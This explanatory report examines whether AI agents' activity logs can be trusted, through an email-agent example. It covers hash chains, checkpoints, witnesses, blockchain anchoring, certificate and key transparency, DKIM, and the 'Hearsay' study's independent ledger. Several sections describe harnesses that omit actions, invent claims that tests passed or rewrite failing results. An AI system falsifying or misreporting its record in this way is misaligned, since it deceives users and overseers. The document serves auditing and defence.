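The prev_hash field links the records into a chain by storing the hash of the complete previous record, including that record's own prev_hash. Before hashing a record, the software puts it into a standard form, because a different order of fields would otherwise change the hash. A session should end with a closing record that contains one hash computed from all the links. Optional fields include a signature, a timestamp from an outside authority, and the name of the component that wrote the record.

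To protect privacy, the draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, so this entry would show Ana that the agent called an email tool, but not who received the message or what was attached. She could check the exact parameters against the hash, but she would have to get them from somewhere else. The draft allows a provider to keep such data in a separate system but doesn't require it.

A valid chain also doesn't show that its hashes correspond to any actual data. In the draft's example, the hash of a sanctions check's parameters begins with e3b0c442, as does the SHA-256 hash of an empty input. It is surely a placeholder, but the checks the draft prescribes would accept it because they test only whether the field is present.

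The record_phase field has a similar problem. Sharif added it because a record written before an action can show that a permission check came first. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the draft requires such a record before the agent sends any message, though an ordinary email assistant would probably not be in that class. But the field is only a statement by whoever writes the log. One record in the draft's example is marked as written before a tool call, yet it gives the call's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known until the call ended.

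The format also has no field for a simple approval by the user, though it can record that the agent referred a question to a person or that a person overrode the agent. A provider that wanted to log Ana's button press would have to add its own detail.

Each session has its own chain, and the first record must have an empty prev_hash. Someone could therefore delete all of Monday's session without breaking any link in Sunday's or Tuesday's. Sharif recommends but does not require storing each session's closing hash in a separate append-only system, which would expose the deletion. From trust level L2 upward, he also recommends that a component other than the agent write the records, such as a gateway that all the agent's requests pass through. He argues that such a component has no incentive to leave anything out. This is true if an outside company runs the gateway. If Ana's provider runs it,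 the gateway is independent of the agent but not of the provider.

The draft replaces a record deleted for privacy reasons with a "tombstone". The next record's prev_hash doesn't match the tombstone, so the tombstone includes the original record's hash, and checking software accepts the break. The chain protects that hash but not the rest of the tombstone, such as the reason for the deletion or the type of action. *aiAuthZ* solves this more cleanly because its row hashes cover a digest of the contents, not the contents themselves. The system can therefore erase the contents without breaking the chain, and it logs the erasure as a new row.

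### What a successful check proves

Suppose Ana saved a signed checkpoint of the eight-entry log on Monday night. On Friday she checks that checkpoint's signature, an inclusion proof for entry 7, and a consistency proof between Monday's checkpoint and Friday's. If all three checks succeed, she knows that someone with the provider's key signed Monday's checkpoint, that entry 7 had the same wording then as it does now, and that Friday's log begins with the same eight entries in the same order. Meiklejohn and colleagues define such a log as secure if it is hard to make a valid inclusion proof for an entry that isn't in the log, or a valid consistency proof for a log that has changed in any way other than by appending entries.

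This conclusion holds only if the hash function is sound, the public key belongs to the provider, and Ana saved the checkpoint herself on Monday rather than relying on a copy the provider sends her on Friday. She can't tell from these checks whether other people saw the same log, or whether entry 7 was true when the harness wrote it.

The checks show that the entry existed by the time Ana saved the checkpoint on Monday night. The harness could have written it at any time before that, so the checks don't confirm that the email left at 10:14. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes anchoring hashes of agents' records on a blockchain, calls this kind of result an "existence and integrity proof".

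*Mandato* (2026) combines a hash chain with time-stamped Merkle roots and says that an auditor can verify the log's completeness without trusting its operator. This can be true of the entries, since a missing one would break the chain or fail to match a root, but not of actions that were never logged. Zhao's short proof is that leaving out an action changes neither the signed entries nor the checkpoint computed from them, so both still pass verification.

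A failed check doesn't by itself show that anyone meant to deceive, since Sharif lists crashes and damaged storage alongside tampering as causes of a broken chain. If the provider signed both checkpoints and can't connect them, Ana can show the pair to a regulator, who can demand the missing proof. Ana could prove that an entry had changed since Monday, but she couldn't prove what it used to say unless she had saved a copy, because a hash doesn't contain the text it was made from.

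## What if the provider controls the log?

Ana's checks all compare the log with something she saved earlier. If she saved nothing, the provider can rewrite any entry and seal the log again.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source tool by Brian Kuan that lets companies keep a hash-chained log of what their agents do. The project's PyPI page, *halo-record*, calls the log an audit trail "the vendor runs but cannot edit". According to the page, a company that holds its own chain could delete a bad day's entries and reseal it, but the chain would still prove that nobody edited or reordered the entries. After Kuan presented the tool on the forum Hacker News in *Show HN*, under the username brian_kuan, readers correctly objected that someone who holds the whole chain could also edit an entry and reseal it.

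### Removing the lease before and after a checkpoint

Suppose Ana's phone saves a signed checkpoint just after the reply to her landlord, when the log has six entries, and saves another every hour after that. The harness logs the forwarding of the lease at 10:14 as entry 7 and the archiving as entry 8.

In the first case, someone at the provider deletes entry 7 at 10:30. The archiving moves up to seventh place, and the provider signs a new root:

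R7 = H(N1-4 || H(N5-6 || L8))

At 11:00 the phone receives this root with a consistency proof consisting of N1-4, N5-6 and L8, and the proof succeeds. Ana has nothing that shows the log ever contained an entry about her lease, and no later check of the log will reveal that it did.

In the second case, the phone saves the checkpoint for all eight entries at 11:00, before the provider deletes anything. By 15:00 the agent has added three more entries, and the provider then deletes entry 7, leaving ten. At 16:00 the phone requests proof that the ten-entry log extends the eight-entry one. The first eight entries of the new log include one from the afternoon, so their root is no longer R8 and the check fails. Ana now has two checkpoints signed by the provider that cannot belong to the same append-only log.

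The provider could also delete entry 7 and everything after it. Ana's saved checkpoint exposes this too, because it records that the log had eight entries. If the provider waits until the shortened log has grown past eight entries, the consistency proof fails.

Sequence numbers would not reveal a deletion if the provider can renumber the entries. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording multi-agent systems, has separate components number the entries. These components keep their signing keys in protected hardware and continuously publish their roots to an outside log. A deleted entry then leaves a visible gap, but only on the channels that these components watch.

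### Waiting to see who complains

A provider can also hold entries back until it knows whether they will cause trouble. The letting agency didn't thank Ana until Friday. If the provider issued one checkpoint a week, on Saturdays, it could decide on Friday evening whether to include the lease in Monday's log. With hourly checkpoints, it has to decide by 11:00 on Monday, before anyone has complained.

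Frequent checkpoints also expose backdated entries. Suppose the provider writes an entry on Friday stating that Ana approved the forwarding. It can date the entry Monday, but it can't insert it among the entries that Monday's checkpoints already cover.

For this to work, Ana's phone must know when to expect each checkpoint and warn her when one doesn't arrive. Kuan argues that a customer will notice a missed checkpoint, but he accepts that vendors will keep to a schedule only if customers or regulators demand it. An outage would also stop a checkpoint from arriving, so a single missed checkpoint proves little.

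### Showing different people different logs

After the second deletion, the provider might keep the original log for Ana and show an auditor the version without the lease, which is called a split view. Each log grows normally and passes every test. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that a server can always do this if each person communicates only with the server. Treitz (2026) explains in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* that the consistency check compares a log with what the same person saw before, not with what others see.

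One defense is gossip, in which people who use the same log compare their checkpoints directly. Two signed checkpoints with the same number of entries but different roots prove a split view. But Ana's log concerns only her, so other users have no checkpoint to compare with hers.

Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, solve this for chatbot conversations by having a user's own devices, such as a phone and laptop, exchange root hashes over an encrypted channel. Each root hash covers everything in the account, and both the user and the provider sign it. In a prototype, the security data added 0.9% to the storage for a 21 KB conversation. The auditor could also use the signatures to refuse any version of the log that Ana hadn't signed. This wouldn't protect her if the provider's app held her signing key and could use it without asking her.

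Xing and colleagues reject a shared public log because conversations are private and because users may edit, branch and delete them. The second reason is weaker for sent emails, which nobody can take back. Messaging apps have addressed the privacy problem by putting every user's entries into one log in scrambled form. A provider could similarly combine the roots of all its users' logs in one tree, and Ana could then compare her copy of the tree's checkpoint with anyone else's.

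### Witnesses

With witnesses, users don't have to find one another to compare checkpoints. In the scheme by Meiklejohn and colleagues, each witness co-signs a new checkpoint only after checking that it is consistent with earlier ones. Ana's app would accept a checkpoint only if it had enough co-signatures.

The number of co-signatures the app should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. If there are n witnesses and the app requires k co-signatures, two conflicting checkpoints need 2k in total, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness never does. With three witnesses and a requirement of two, a single dishonest witness makes a split view possible. If the app requires all three, a split view is possible only if all three are dishonest, but an outage at any one of them blocks every new checkpoint.

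Designers of agent logs have begun to adopt this idea. In *NovaFabric* (2026), each customer has a separate log that witnesses co-sign. An individual draft submitted to the IETF has witnesses publish their signatures outside the log keeper's control, so the log keeper can't withhold them. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for recording AI decisions, warns that a compromised or colluding witness can sign conflicting versions, and that exposing this requires comparison with other witnesses or observers.

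In halo-record, a witness stores only the number of records and the hash at the head of the chain, so it never receives an email. Anyone can run a witness, but one that the vendor runs proves nothing to the vendor's customers. Kuan plans to fund the project with a hosted witness service. Vendors would presumably pay for it, since he told Help Net Security that they adopt such logs because "it closes deals". When a forum reader remarked that no well-known organization hosts a witness, Kuan agreed and asked whether an audit firm or a standards body might do so.

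This business model suits companies that can demand evidence before they sign a contract, but Ana can't negotiate with her provider. Another reader argued that a customer who receives the log promptly doesn't need a paid witness. This is correct for deletions, because her phone can store checkpoints for free. She would still need outside witnesses to detect a split view, or to have a record if she lost the phone.

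### Agent Flight Recorder

Anchoring means publishing a log's hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers copy and no single company can easily revise. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built a system that does this and report its measured costs in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026).

Their recorder intercepts each tool call and writes an event with eight fields. These include the action the model proposed, what actually ran, its effects, and any human approval, with the approver's identity and the prompt that person saw. The events form a hash chain. Every 100 events, in the standard setup, the recorder also builds a Merkle tree with root Mₜ and links it to the previous batch:

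Rₜ = H(Mₜ || Rₜ₋₁)

It then publishes Rₜ on the blockchain with a pointer to the previous batch. The contents of the events stay off the blockchain. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next batch's pointer no longer matches.

Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. The cost of anchoring depends mostly on the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network and projected these prices for 100,000 events. The last column is for a second-layer network, which processes transactions more cheaply and settles them on Ethereum in bulk.

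| Events per anchor | Time between anchors, at one event per second | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a second-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

An email agent adds log entries much more slowly. Ana's logged six on Monday, and at that rate a batch of 100 would take more than two weeks to fill, leaving the provider time to edit the entries before they are anchored. Her log would need anchors at fixed times instead. At the second-layer price, one anchor an hour would cost about $20 a year, and a single anchor could cover all of the provider's users.

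Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last event because no later event stores its hash. Adding the Merkle trees exposed all twenty changes. These figures overstate the protection Ana would have, because the old hashes stayed in place in the tests, while a provider would recompute them.

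Another of their tests is closer to what a provider could do. They recorded a second, internally valid history and checked it against the roots of the original. They detected all ten false histories with anchoring and none without it.

### Does anchoring remove trust in the provider?

Bindschaedler and colleagues write that a third party with the event and its proof can verify the record "with no trust in the operator". This holds only for changes made after anchoring, as the paper's list of limitations largely acknowledges. The provider can still delete the lease entry at 10:30 and anchor the shortened log at 11:00. It can also delay an anchor, and no one will notice unless they are watching for it.

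*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* also points out that a compromised logging system can suppress the real message and anchor a harmless substitute, which the blockchain will then preserve just as it would have preserved the original.

The provider also keeps the events themselves, and the blockchain can't replace any that the provider loses or withholds. The provider has to tell people which blockchain account is its own, and it could name one account to Ana and another to the auditor. That would bring back the split view unless Ana and the auditor compared the accounts they were given.

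The case for a blockchain is strongest when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on one, but didn't test either alternative. Ana and her provider could agree on witnesses when she signs up, so a blockchain would add little for her.

### Website certificates

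Certificate Transparency has dealt with untrusted log keepers for more than a decade. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' identities, record the certificates they issue in public logs. For each submission, the log's operator returns a signed promise to include the certificate, typically within 24 hours. The major browsers with a published policy require promises from at least two of the seven or eight logs that each browser trusts.

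Software does nearly all the checking. Organizations called monitors download entire logs and alert website owners to certificates for their domains. Such scrutiny exposed rogue certificates from Symantec, then a large certificate authority. Browsers verify the signature on the log keeper's promise to include a certificate, but according to Treitz, none of the browsers examined confirms for itself that the certificate is in the log. Doing so would take time and reveal to the log keeper which site the user was visiting.

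Chrome gets around this by sampling. Some users' browsers send a random selection of promises to Google, which checks whether the logs kept them. If Chrome checks each certificate with probability p and an attacker uses false certificates n times, the chance of detection is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is one in 10,000. An attacker who uses false certificates 10,000 times has a 63% chance of being detected, but one who targets a single person once has only a 0.01% chance. Sampling therefore protects large groups much better than individuals. A provider that deletes one email from one user's log is like the second attacker, so Ana's phone should check every checkpoint, which uses almost none of the phone's resources.

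Treitz's formal analysis shows that Chrome's method removes the need to trust the logs for any certificate it checks, as long as Google's monitor is honest. A dishonest monitor could receive a false certificate and ignore it.

Most log failures have been accidental. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six cases a log never included a certificate despite a promise to include it, and in four it signed contradictory roots. Only one of the 23 resulted from a security breach. In 2017, an Amazon outage caused Venafi's log to restore data automatically and publish inconsistent roots (Topletz, 2017, *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*). Automated checks have also caught broken promises. In *DigiCert working to address log issues*, DeBlasio (2025) wrote on behalf of Chrome's team that its audits were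 regularly reporting violations by two logs, and asked their operator, DigiCert, to stop accepting certificates there.

Ayer notes that a Certificate Transparency log that signs contradictory roots has to be retired, whether it failed by accident or on purpose. Browsers can enforce this by no longer trusting the log, but nobody has comparable power over the log of Ana's agent.

Public logs also fail when nobody monitors them properly. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's best-known addresses without permission. The first dated from February 2024, but Cloudflare learned of them only around September 2025. Cloudflare runs certificate logs itself and offers its customers alerts. According to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple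 rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*, Cloudflare admitted that its alerts had failed for this type of certificate and that it hadn't set up adequate filtering.

### Keys in messaging apps

Messaging apps have a problem closer to Ana's, because their logs concern private individuals. An encrypted messenger asks the company's server for each contact's public key. A dishonest server could hand out its own key and read the messages. For years, Signal's defense was a "safety number" that two users could compare in person. Neal (2021) cites user studies that found this procedure nearly unusable, because people had trouble finding it and even experts misunderstood it. The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* reports that almost nobody compared the numbers.

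In August 2026 Signal introduced an automatic check of users' keys, which *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) explains. Signal logs every change to users' keys, with the identifiers and keys scrambled so that auditors can't read them. The auditors confirm that each update preserves the earlier entries, and they sign only one version of the log. Each user's app regularly looks up that user's own keys in the log, but the user still has to tap to check a contact's key.

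Trail of Bits (2026), a security company and one of the auditors, says the Signal app accepts a version of the log only if Trail of Bits, Cloudflare and Signal have all signed it within the past seven days. A malicious server could therefore maintain a split view for at most a week before users saw warnings. Signal's own signature offers no protection against Signal, so the safeguard depends on the other two. Trail of Bits does this work without pay. The Next Web reports that Cloudflare has also audited WhatsApp's keys since September 2024. In Apple's iMessage, users' own devices verify the consistency proofs and can detect split views, according to Apple's *Advancing iMessage security*.

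Neither Yen nor Trail of Bits reports that the new system has caught a false key. But these apps show that companies can run such checks for very large numbers of people without revealing anyone's private data to the auditors.

The auditors can't tell whether an entry is true. If someone adds a false key to Signal's log in the proper way, the auditors will sign it, and the owner's app has to detect the false key, which it can do because it created the real one. Ana's phone took no part in forwarding her lease, so it has no record of its own to compare with the agent's entry.

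## Can an unaltered log be false or incomplete?

Witnesses and auditors can confirm that a log has kept its entries, but they depend on whoever wrote the entries, in Ana's case the harness, to record events accurately and completely. If the harness never logs the forwarded lease, or logs an approval Ana never gave, every hash and signature will still verify. Dai and colleagues tested this problem and a remedy in *Hearsay*.

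### False records with valid hash chains

Aider is an open-source coding agent whose harness saves the conversation to a file. Dai and colleagues altered the function that writes the model's replies to that file, then ran the agent 28 times. In 14 runs, the harness left out the model's first reply. In the other 14, it added a closing paragraph, which the model never wrote, reporting that the agent had rerun the tests and that all had passed. The hash chain over the record verified in all 28 runs.

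This result follows from how a hash chain works, so 28 runs provide little more evidence than one. Zhao cites the same runs alongside the proof that signatures and hash chains cannot show that a log is complete.

More worryingly, when Claude Sonnet 5 read the 14 records with the invented paragraph and explained what had happened, it quoted the paragraph as the agent's own report every time.

### Sixteen frameworks

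None of the sixteen agent frameworks in the audit fully met the standard that an outsider can check the record against something the harness did not write. Three partially met it because they keep a log meant for auditing, but a reader still has to trust the harness that wrote the log. The other thirteen had no such log.

Fourteen frameworks either keep no lasting record of a session or rewrite or delete the record in normal operation. Only aider and deepseek-harness scored higher on a finer scale, and of the two, only deepseek-harness has a checksum over its own record. Most of the frameworks therefore lack even the append-only record that a hash chain would protect.

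Language models scored the frameworks and had to quote the relevant lines of source code. A model from a different company repeated the audit and also found no framework that met the standard. Two people checked 33 of the scores and agreed with 26, but their sample didn't include any scores for tamper evidence. The frameworks are mostly for coding and include OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Dai and colleagues left out Claude Code because its source is not public. For the same reason, the audit can't show what Muse, Dots or Claude Cowork record internally.

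### Records that lose actions by accident

SWE-agent, another open-source coding agent, saved incomplete records without any tampering. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them were missing from the saved records of 19 runs. Of these, 21 were lost when the model sent several calls at once, which SWE-agent doesn't accept, and 14 when it added a setting that SWE-agent rejects. SWE-agent refused these calls and notified the model, but saved neither the calls nor the refusals. The other two losses remain unexplained.

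Leaving a refused call out of the log is less serious than leaving out a sent email, because the refused call had no effect. But if Ana's agent had first tried to send the lease to a wrong address and the harness had refused, she would probably want to know before letting the agent send anything else.

The losses also depended on the model. Dai and colleagues counted 4 misleading SWE-agent records out of 28 with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5. A harness that logs correctly with one model may start losing entries when its provider switches to another. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 were misleading: 31 from SWE-agent and 2 from aider.

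*Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loss outside coding. The researchers' software prepared records of function-calling and customer-service tasks for AI judges. It copied the text of each message but not the separate field that holds tool calls. Agents often leave the text empty when they call a tool, so 53 of the 60 steps the judges had to assess were blank, even though every file matched its recorded hash.

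Two checking programs also passed the files. One hashed the loaded text twice and compared the results, so it could never detect a change. The judges didn't identify the fault either. A judge based on Claude Opus 5 mostly declined to answer on blank steps, but one based on GPT-5.6 Luna marked 22 of 27 blank steps as errors although the agent had acted correctly.

Xia and colleagues studied one pipeline with 30 recorded tasks, and chose it because they had already found the fault, so their result can't show how common such losses are. But the same mechanism could easily affect email. If an activity screen displayed only message text, Ana would see what her agent had written to her but none of the emails it had sent.

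### Can a reader spot a false record?

Dai and colleagues gave three language models the records of 140 coding runs, in which five harnesses each attempted fourteen tasks twice. Eight tasks recreated failures from production systems, such as a program that reports success for work it never did. The other six came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The models had to name the underlying fault and quote passages as evidence.

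They also looked for tampering in 115 records, each of which had an altered copy in which a script had left out, rewritten or invented an entry. Human volunteers did smaller versions of both tests.

| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered copies | Flagged unaltered originals | Quotations it called corroborated | Quotations corroborated under the study's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% | 87% | 69% |
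| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% | 94% | 48% |
| Volunteers | 11 of 14 runs | 37% | 10% | Not measured | Not measured |

The records clearly helped the models find out what went wrong. When the models had only the final code, they named the fault in 3% to 17% of runs. By analogy, a full and accurate record would probably help Ana understand why the agent forwarded her lease.

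Readers were much worse at telling whether a log had been altered. Gemini flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. When the altered entry was small, it flagged 97% of the altered copies and 83% of the originals, so it was mostly flagging logs whether or not they had been altered.

Even Claude's low rate of false alarms would be a problem in practice, because most logs are presumably honest. If 10 records in 1,000 were false, Claude would flag about 5 of them and about 52 honest ones, at the rates in the table. However, these alterations were harder to spot than crude tampering, because the researchers had refined their script until Claude could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy when it saw both side by side.

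Omissions, the problem in Ana's case, were especially hard to notice. The volunteers flagged 35% of the records with a missing entry, and Claude flagged 39%. DeepSeek flagged 22%, hardly more than the 20% of originals it wrongly flagged.

Asking models directly about a record's accuracy helped them catch inventions but not omissions. Dai and colleagues returned to the aider records that the harness had falsified as it wrote them, and asked whether each was a faithful account. Claude rejected all 14 records with the invented paragraph, though it had quoted that paragraph without objection when asked only what happened. It also rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but it rejected 5 of 13 honest records too, so the difference was too small to be useful. DeepSeek rejected more honest records than records with a missing reply.

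The table's last two columns show how well the models judged their own evidence. Under the study's rule, a quotation counted as corroborated if it came from a source other than the agent's own account, such as a tool's output. In Ana's record, a "202 Accepted" response from the mail service would count, but the agent's "I've replied" would not. All three models overrated their evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

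Even this rule is generous, because the harness also writes down what the tools return. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material the harness had not written, which was the output of a failing test and a list of the final code changes that the researchers had supplied themselves. If Ana had only her provider's log, the equivalent share would be zero.

### A second ledger

*Hearsay* addresses this problem with another record of the same run, written by software that the harness doesn't control. Every harness has to exchange text with a model and act on the computer it runs on, so *Hearsay* recorded what happened at both points. A proxy logged every request to the model and every reply. Another program logged the processes that started on the computer, their exit codes (the numbers programs return to indicate success or failure) and the files that changed.

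These entries went into an append-only ledger with its own hash chain and a timestamp from a public service. Another program copied the harness's record as the harness wrote it, which exposed any later edits to the file.

Software then compared the two accounts. It split the harness's record into units, each consisting of a reply from the model, the details of a tool call, or a tool's result. It looked for each of the ledger's units in the record, to find omissions, and for each of the record's units in the ledger, to find inventions and rewritten entries. Applied to Ana's task, the comparison might produce these findings:

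| Ledger | Harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks to forward the lease | No such request | Omission |
| The model drafts a reply that accepts the renewal | A reply that declines it | Rewritten entry |
| Nothing | The model reports that the agency asked for the lease | Invention |

Both directions are necessary. A search that started only from the ledger would find the missing request but not the invented report.

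The comparison doesn't depend on a reader's judgment, which mattered because simply giving the three models the ledger along with the record changed the share of runs in which they named the fault by about two points at most. The models mostly quoted the agent's own words from the ledger, which could show that the agent had said them but not that they were true.

### How often the comparison worked

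In the 28 falsified aider runs, the comparison detected all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented paragraphs. The researchers then tested it on unseen records, one at a time, as an auditor would.

| Records | Alterations reported | Unaltered records flagged for invented or rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 under the exemptions named in advance |
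| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses with GPT-5.5 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The number of false alarms in the first row depends on which entries the rules exempt. The rules need exemptions because a harness may legitimately record text that never reaches the model. With only the exemptions that the researchers had named beforehand, the comparison flagged 37 unaltered records. Most of these ended with a tool result that the harness had no reason to send back to the model. The researchers had foreseen this for one harness and extended the exemption to two others after seeing the records, so 37 is the fairer measure of how the rules would have performed on that day.

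The tests with GPT-5.5 are better evidence because the researchers fixed every rule before those records existed. The comparison found all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewritten entries and 29 of 30 omissions in the 66 altered records. It also reported missing text in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, correctly, because SWE-agent had lost that text.

A check that flags nothing may be too lenient. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with ledgers from the wrong runs, and the check flagged all of them.

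The 52 of 56 in the last row includes a correction. The scoring script the researchers registered in advance couldn't properly read one harness's database and counted only 3 of its 8 omissions. After they decoded the database, the comparison found all 8.

In the final test, DeepSeek V4 Pro received the rules and the ledger and tried to add inventions that would escape detection. It failed in all 65 attempts that used new text but succeeded in all 35 that repeated a genuine passage from the same run, because the check tested only whether the ledger contained the passage, not how many times. After a one-line repair, the check caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but the repair also caused some false alarms on one harness's records.

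The system's proxy typically added about a millisecond to each call to the model. The ledger needed to hold only slightly more data than the records it checked, though the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much space because it stored duplicates.

### From code to email

Hash chains have the same limits for email as for code. The detection rates may not apply to email, because they come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes and from alterations made by a script.

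SWE-agent's lost calls are the closest thing in the study to a field test, and the comparison did somewhat worse on them. It flagged 15 of the 19 records that lacked a call, compared with 29 of 30 constructed omissions. The study didn't look for cases where providers falsified records on purpose, so it gives no estimate of how often that happens. It also makes no claim about the intentions of any framework's developers.

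Email also lacks an equivalent of the exit code that researchers used to detect false results in coding tests. In one experiment, the harness changed a failing test's output to a pass before sending it to the model. The proxy recorded what the harness sent, so it logged the false result as genuine. The researchers detected the deception from the test program's exit code in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

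An email agent could likewise report a rejected email to its model as sent. But the mail service that accepts or rejects the email runs on someone else's computers, so the exit code of a program on the agent's machine would at best show that the program had finished, not that the email had left. Detecting the false report would require the ledger to include the mail service's response, recorded before the harness could change it.

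The comparison can also miss a change to a tool result that arrives at the very end of a task. If the task stops before the harness passes the result back to the model, the result never reaches the proxy. For this reason, the comparison missed one rewritten entry, in which a final test result was changed from "FAILED" to "PASSED". If Ana's agent reached a time limit just after trying to send her reply, the harness could likewise change an error into a confirmation without being detected.

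Approvals are probably the most important gap for Ana. The comparison doesn't check text that the harness records as coming from the user, because neither the proxy nor the program on the computer can observe what the user did. The harness could falsely record that Ana had approved the forwarding, and even send the same statement to the model. The ledger would show that the model received the statement, but it couldn't show whether Ana had approved anything. Detecting this would take a recorder on her side, such as another company's app that signed each approval on her phone.

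### When one company runs everything

Dai and colleagues ran the ledger themselves, and their design assumes that the ledger's operator is honest. A dishonest operator could rewrite the ledger to match a false record, and comparing the two would then reveal no discrepancy.

The researchers could address this doubt because another company supplied the model and stored its own copies of the calls. Its copies of the 708 calls in the 84 runs matched the ledger, and the researchers reached the same findings when they used the copies instead. Such copies may be incomplete, however. For the two harnesses that the researchers tested later, the model company returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls.

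Many consumer assistants have no such outside copy. OpenAI, for example, makes the model behind Dots, operates the agents and hosts the computers they work on. If it also kept a ledger of their calls, one company would control both accounts and the model's side of every exchange. Dai and colleagues describe a ledger without an outside copy as only "a consistency check under the operator's control".

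A list of Muse's actions kept by Meta's Sentinel would have the same weakness. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in a signed record of coding agents' tool calls. The agents could not reach the signing keys, but outsiders have to trust Ghosh that the keys stayed where they were supposed to be.

A ledger under the provider's control could still expose accidental losses like SWE-agent's, and an employee who could edit only one of the two accounts would leave a mismatch. If Ana's phone also saved hourly checkpoints of both, the provider would have less than an hour to make them match a false story. These measures would not stop a provider that had decided to falsify both from the start.

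Ana's position is somewhat better if her provider rents its model from another company. The researchers retrieved their copies from the model company as its customers, using an identifier for each call. But Ana has no account with that company and doesn't know the identifiers, so she would presumably need her provider's help or a legal order.

An independent company could also run the proxy, but it would have to make sure that the harness couldn't reach the model by another route. In the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers blocked each harness's network access except through their proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded. An independent company would find this harder to enforce on the provider's servers.

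Claude Cowork's event stream gives the customer a copy of the log, but Anthropic's software still writes every event. If that software failed to report an email, the customer would have a secure copy of an incomplete log. For sent email, at least, other parties keep their own records, including the mail services that carry the message.

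## Which outside records can confirm what was sent?

Ana may be able to check her provider's account of what happened to her lease against outside records, because the email passed through computers that the provider doesn't run. Her mail service, the letting agency and the agency's mail service may each have kept a record of it. Researchers have also proposed stronger records, such as signed receipts from the services an agent uses, but most of these are still prototypes.

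### Mailboxes and server logs

Ana's easiest check is to compare Monday's activity log with her Sent folder. If she finds an email to the agency that isn't in the log, she has found an omission without needing to hear from the agency. She learns much less if the email isn't in the folder, because the agent may have sent it without saving a copy or deleted the copy afterwards. Google's *Resource* page for Gmail messages lists a command that deletes a message immediately and permanently.

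The mail server log would settle the matter, but Ana would have to ask the mail company for it soon.

The agency's copy is the best evidence of what the email contained. Ana should ask for the original message as a file, with all its headers. If the agency simply forwards the email to her, its mail program will create a new message and leave out most of the original headers.

Those headers may also show that software sent the email. GMass, a company that sends bulk email through Gmail accounts, compared a message sent with Gmail's Send button to one sent through Gmail's programming interface. Only the second had an extra "Received" line naming that interface. In an example from Nylas, which sells software for connecting to mailboxes, the same line includes a long number, which probably identifies the application. Such a line would suggest that Ana didn't press Send in Gmail herself, but it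 wouldn't distinguish her agent from an ordinary mail app that uses the same interface. An agent that operates Gmail through a web browser probably wouldn't leave this line.

### What a DKIM signature proves

The agency could have altered its copy or made one up. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), which most large mail services use, protects against this. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) defines the current standard. The sender's mail service signs each email before sending it and puts the signature in the header. The service publishes the matching public key in the domain name system, the directory computers use to look up internet addresses.

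To check the agency's copy, Ana's software would do the following:

1. It reads the signing domain and the name of the key from the signature.
2. It fetches the public key from that domain's directory entry.
3. It hashes the body of the email and compares the result with the hash in the signature.
4. It uses the public key to check the signature over that hash and the signed header lines.

The signature must cover the From line. Crocker and colleagues also recommend signing the To, Cc, Subject and Date lines, but the signer decides whether to include them. An attachment is part of the body, so the signature would normally cover the lease. But a signer can sign only the first part of the body, and anyone could then add material after that part without invalidating the signature.

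If the check succeeds, Ana can prove that her mail service signed a message from her address with exactly this lease attached, and usually that the To line named the agency. The agency couldn't have forged the signature without the mail service's private key.

Ana can't use the DKIM signature to prove who wrote the email. A mail service signs what a logged-in account submits, and the agent used Ana's account with her permission. The service would have signed the email the same way if she had typed it herself. DKIM is designed to separate the signer from the author. The signature identifies a domain, such as gmail.com, which doesn't have to match the one in the From address. If Ana disowned the reply that accepted the renewal, neither she nor the landlord could use DKIM to show whether she wrote it.

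DKIM also doesn't sign the addresses that mail servers deliver a message to. These can differ from the To line, as they do with blind copies. If the agent had blind-copied the lease to a third person, the agency's copy wouldn't show it. Anyone who has a signed email can also send it to new people without breaking the signature.

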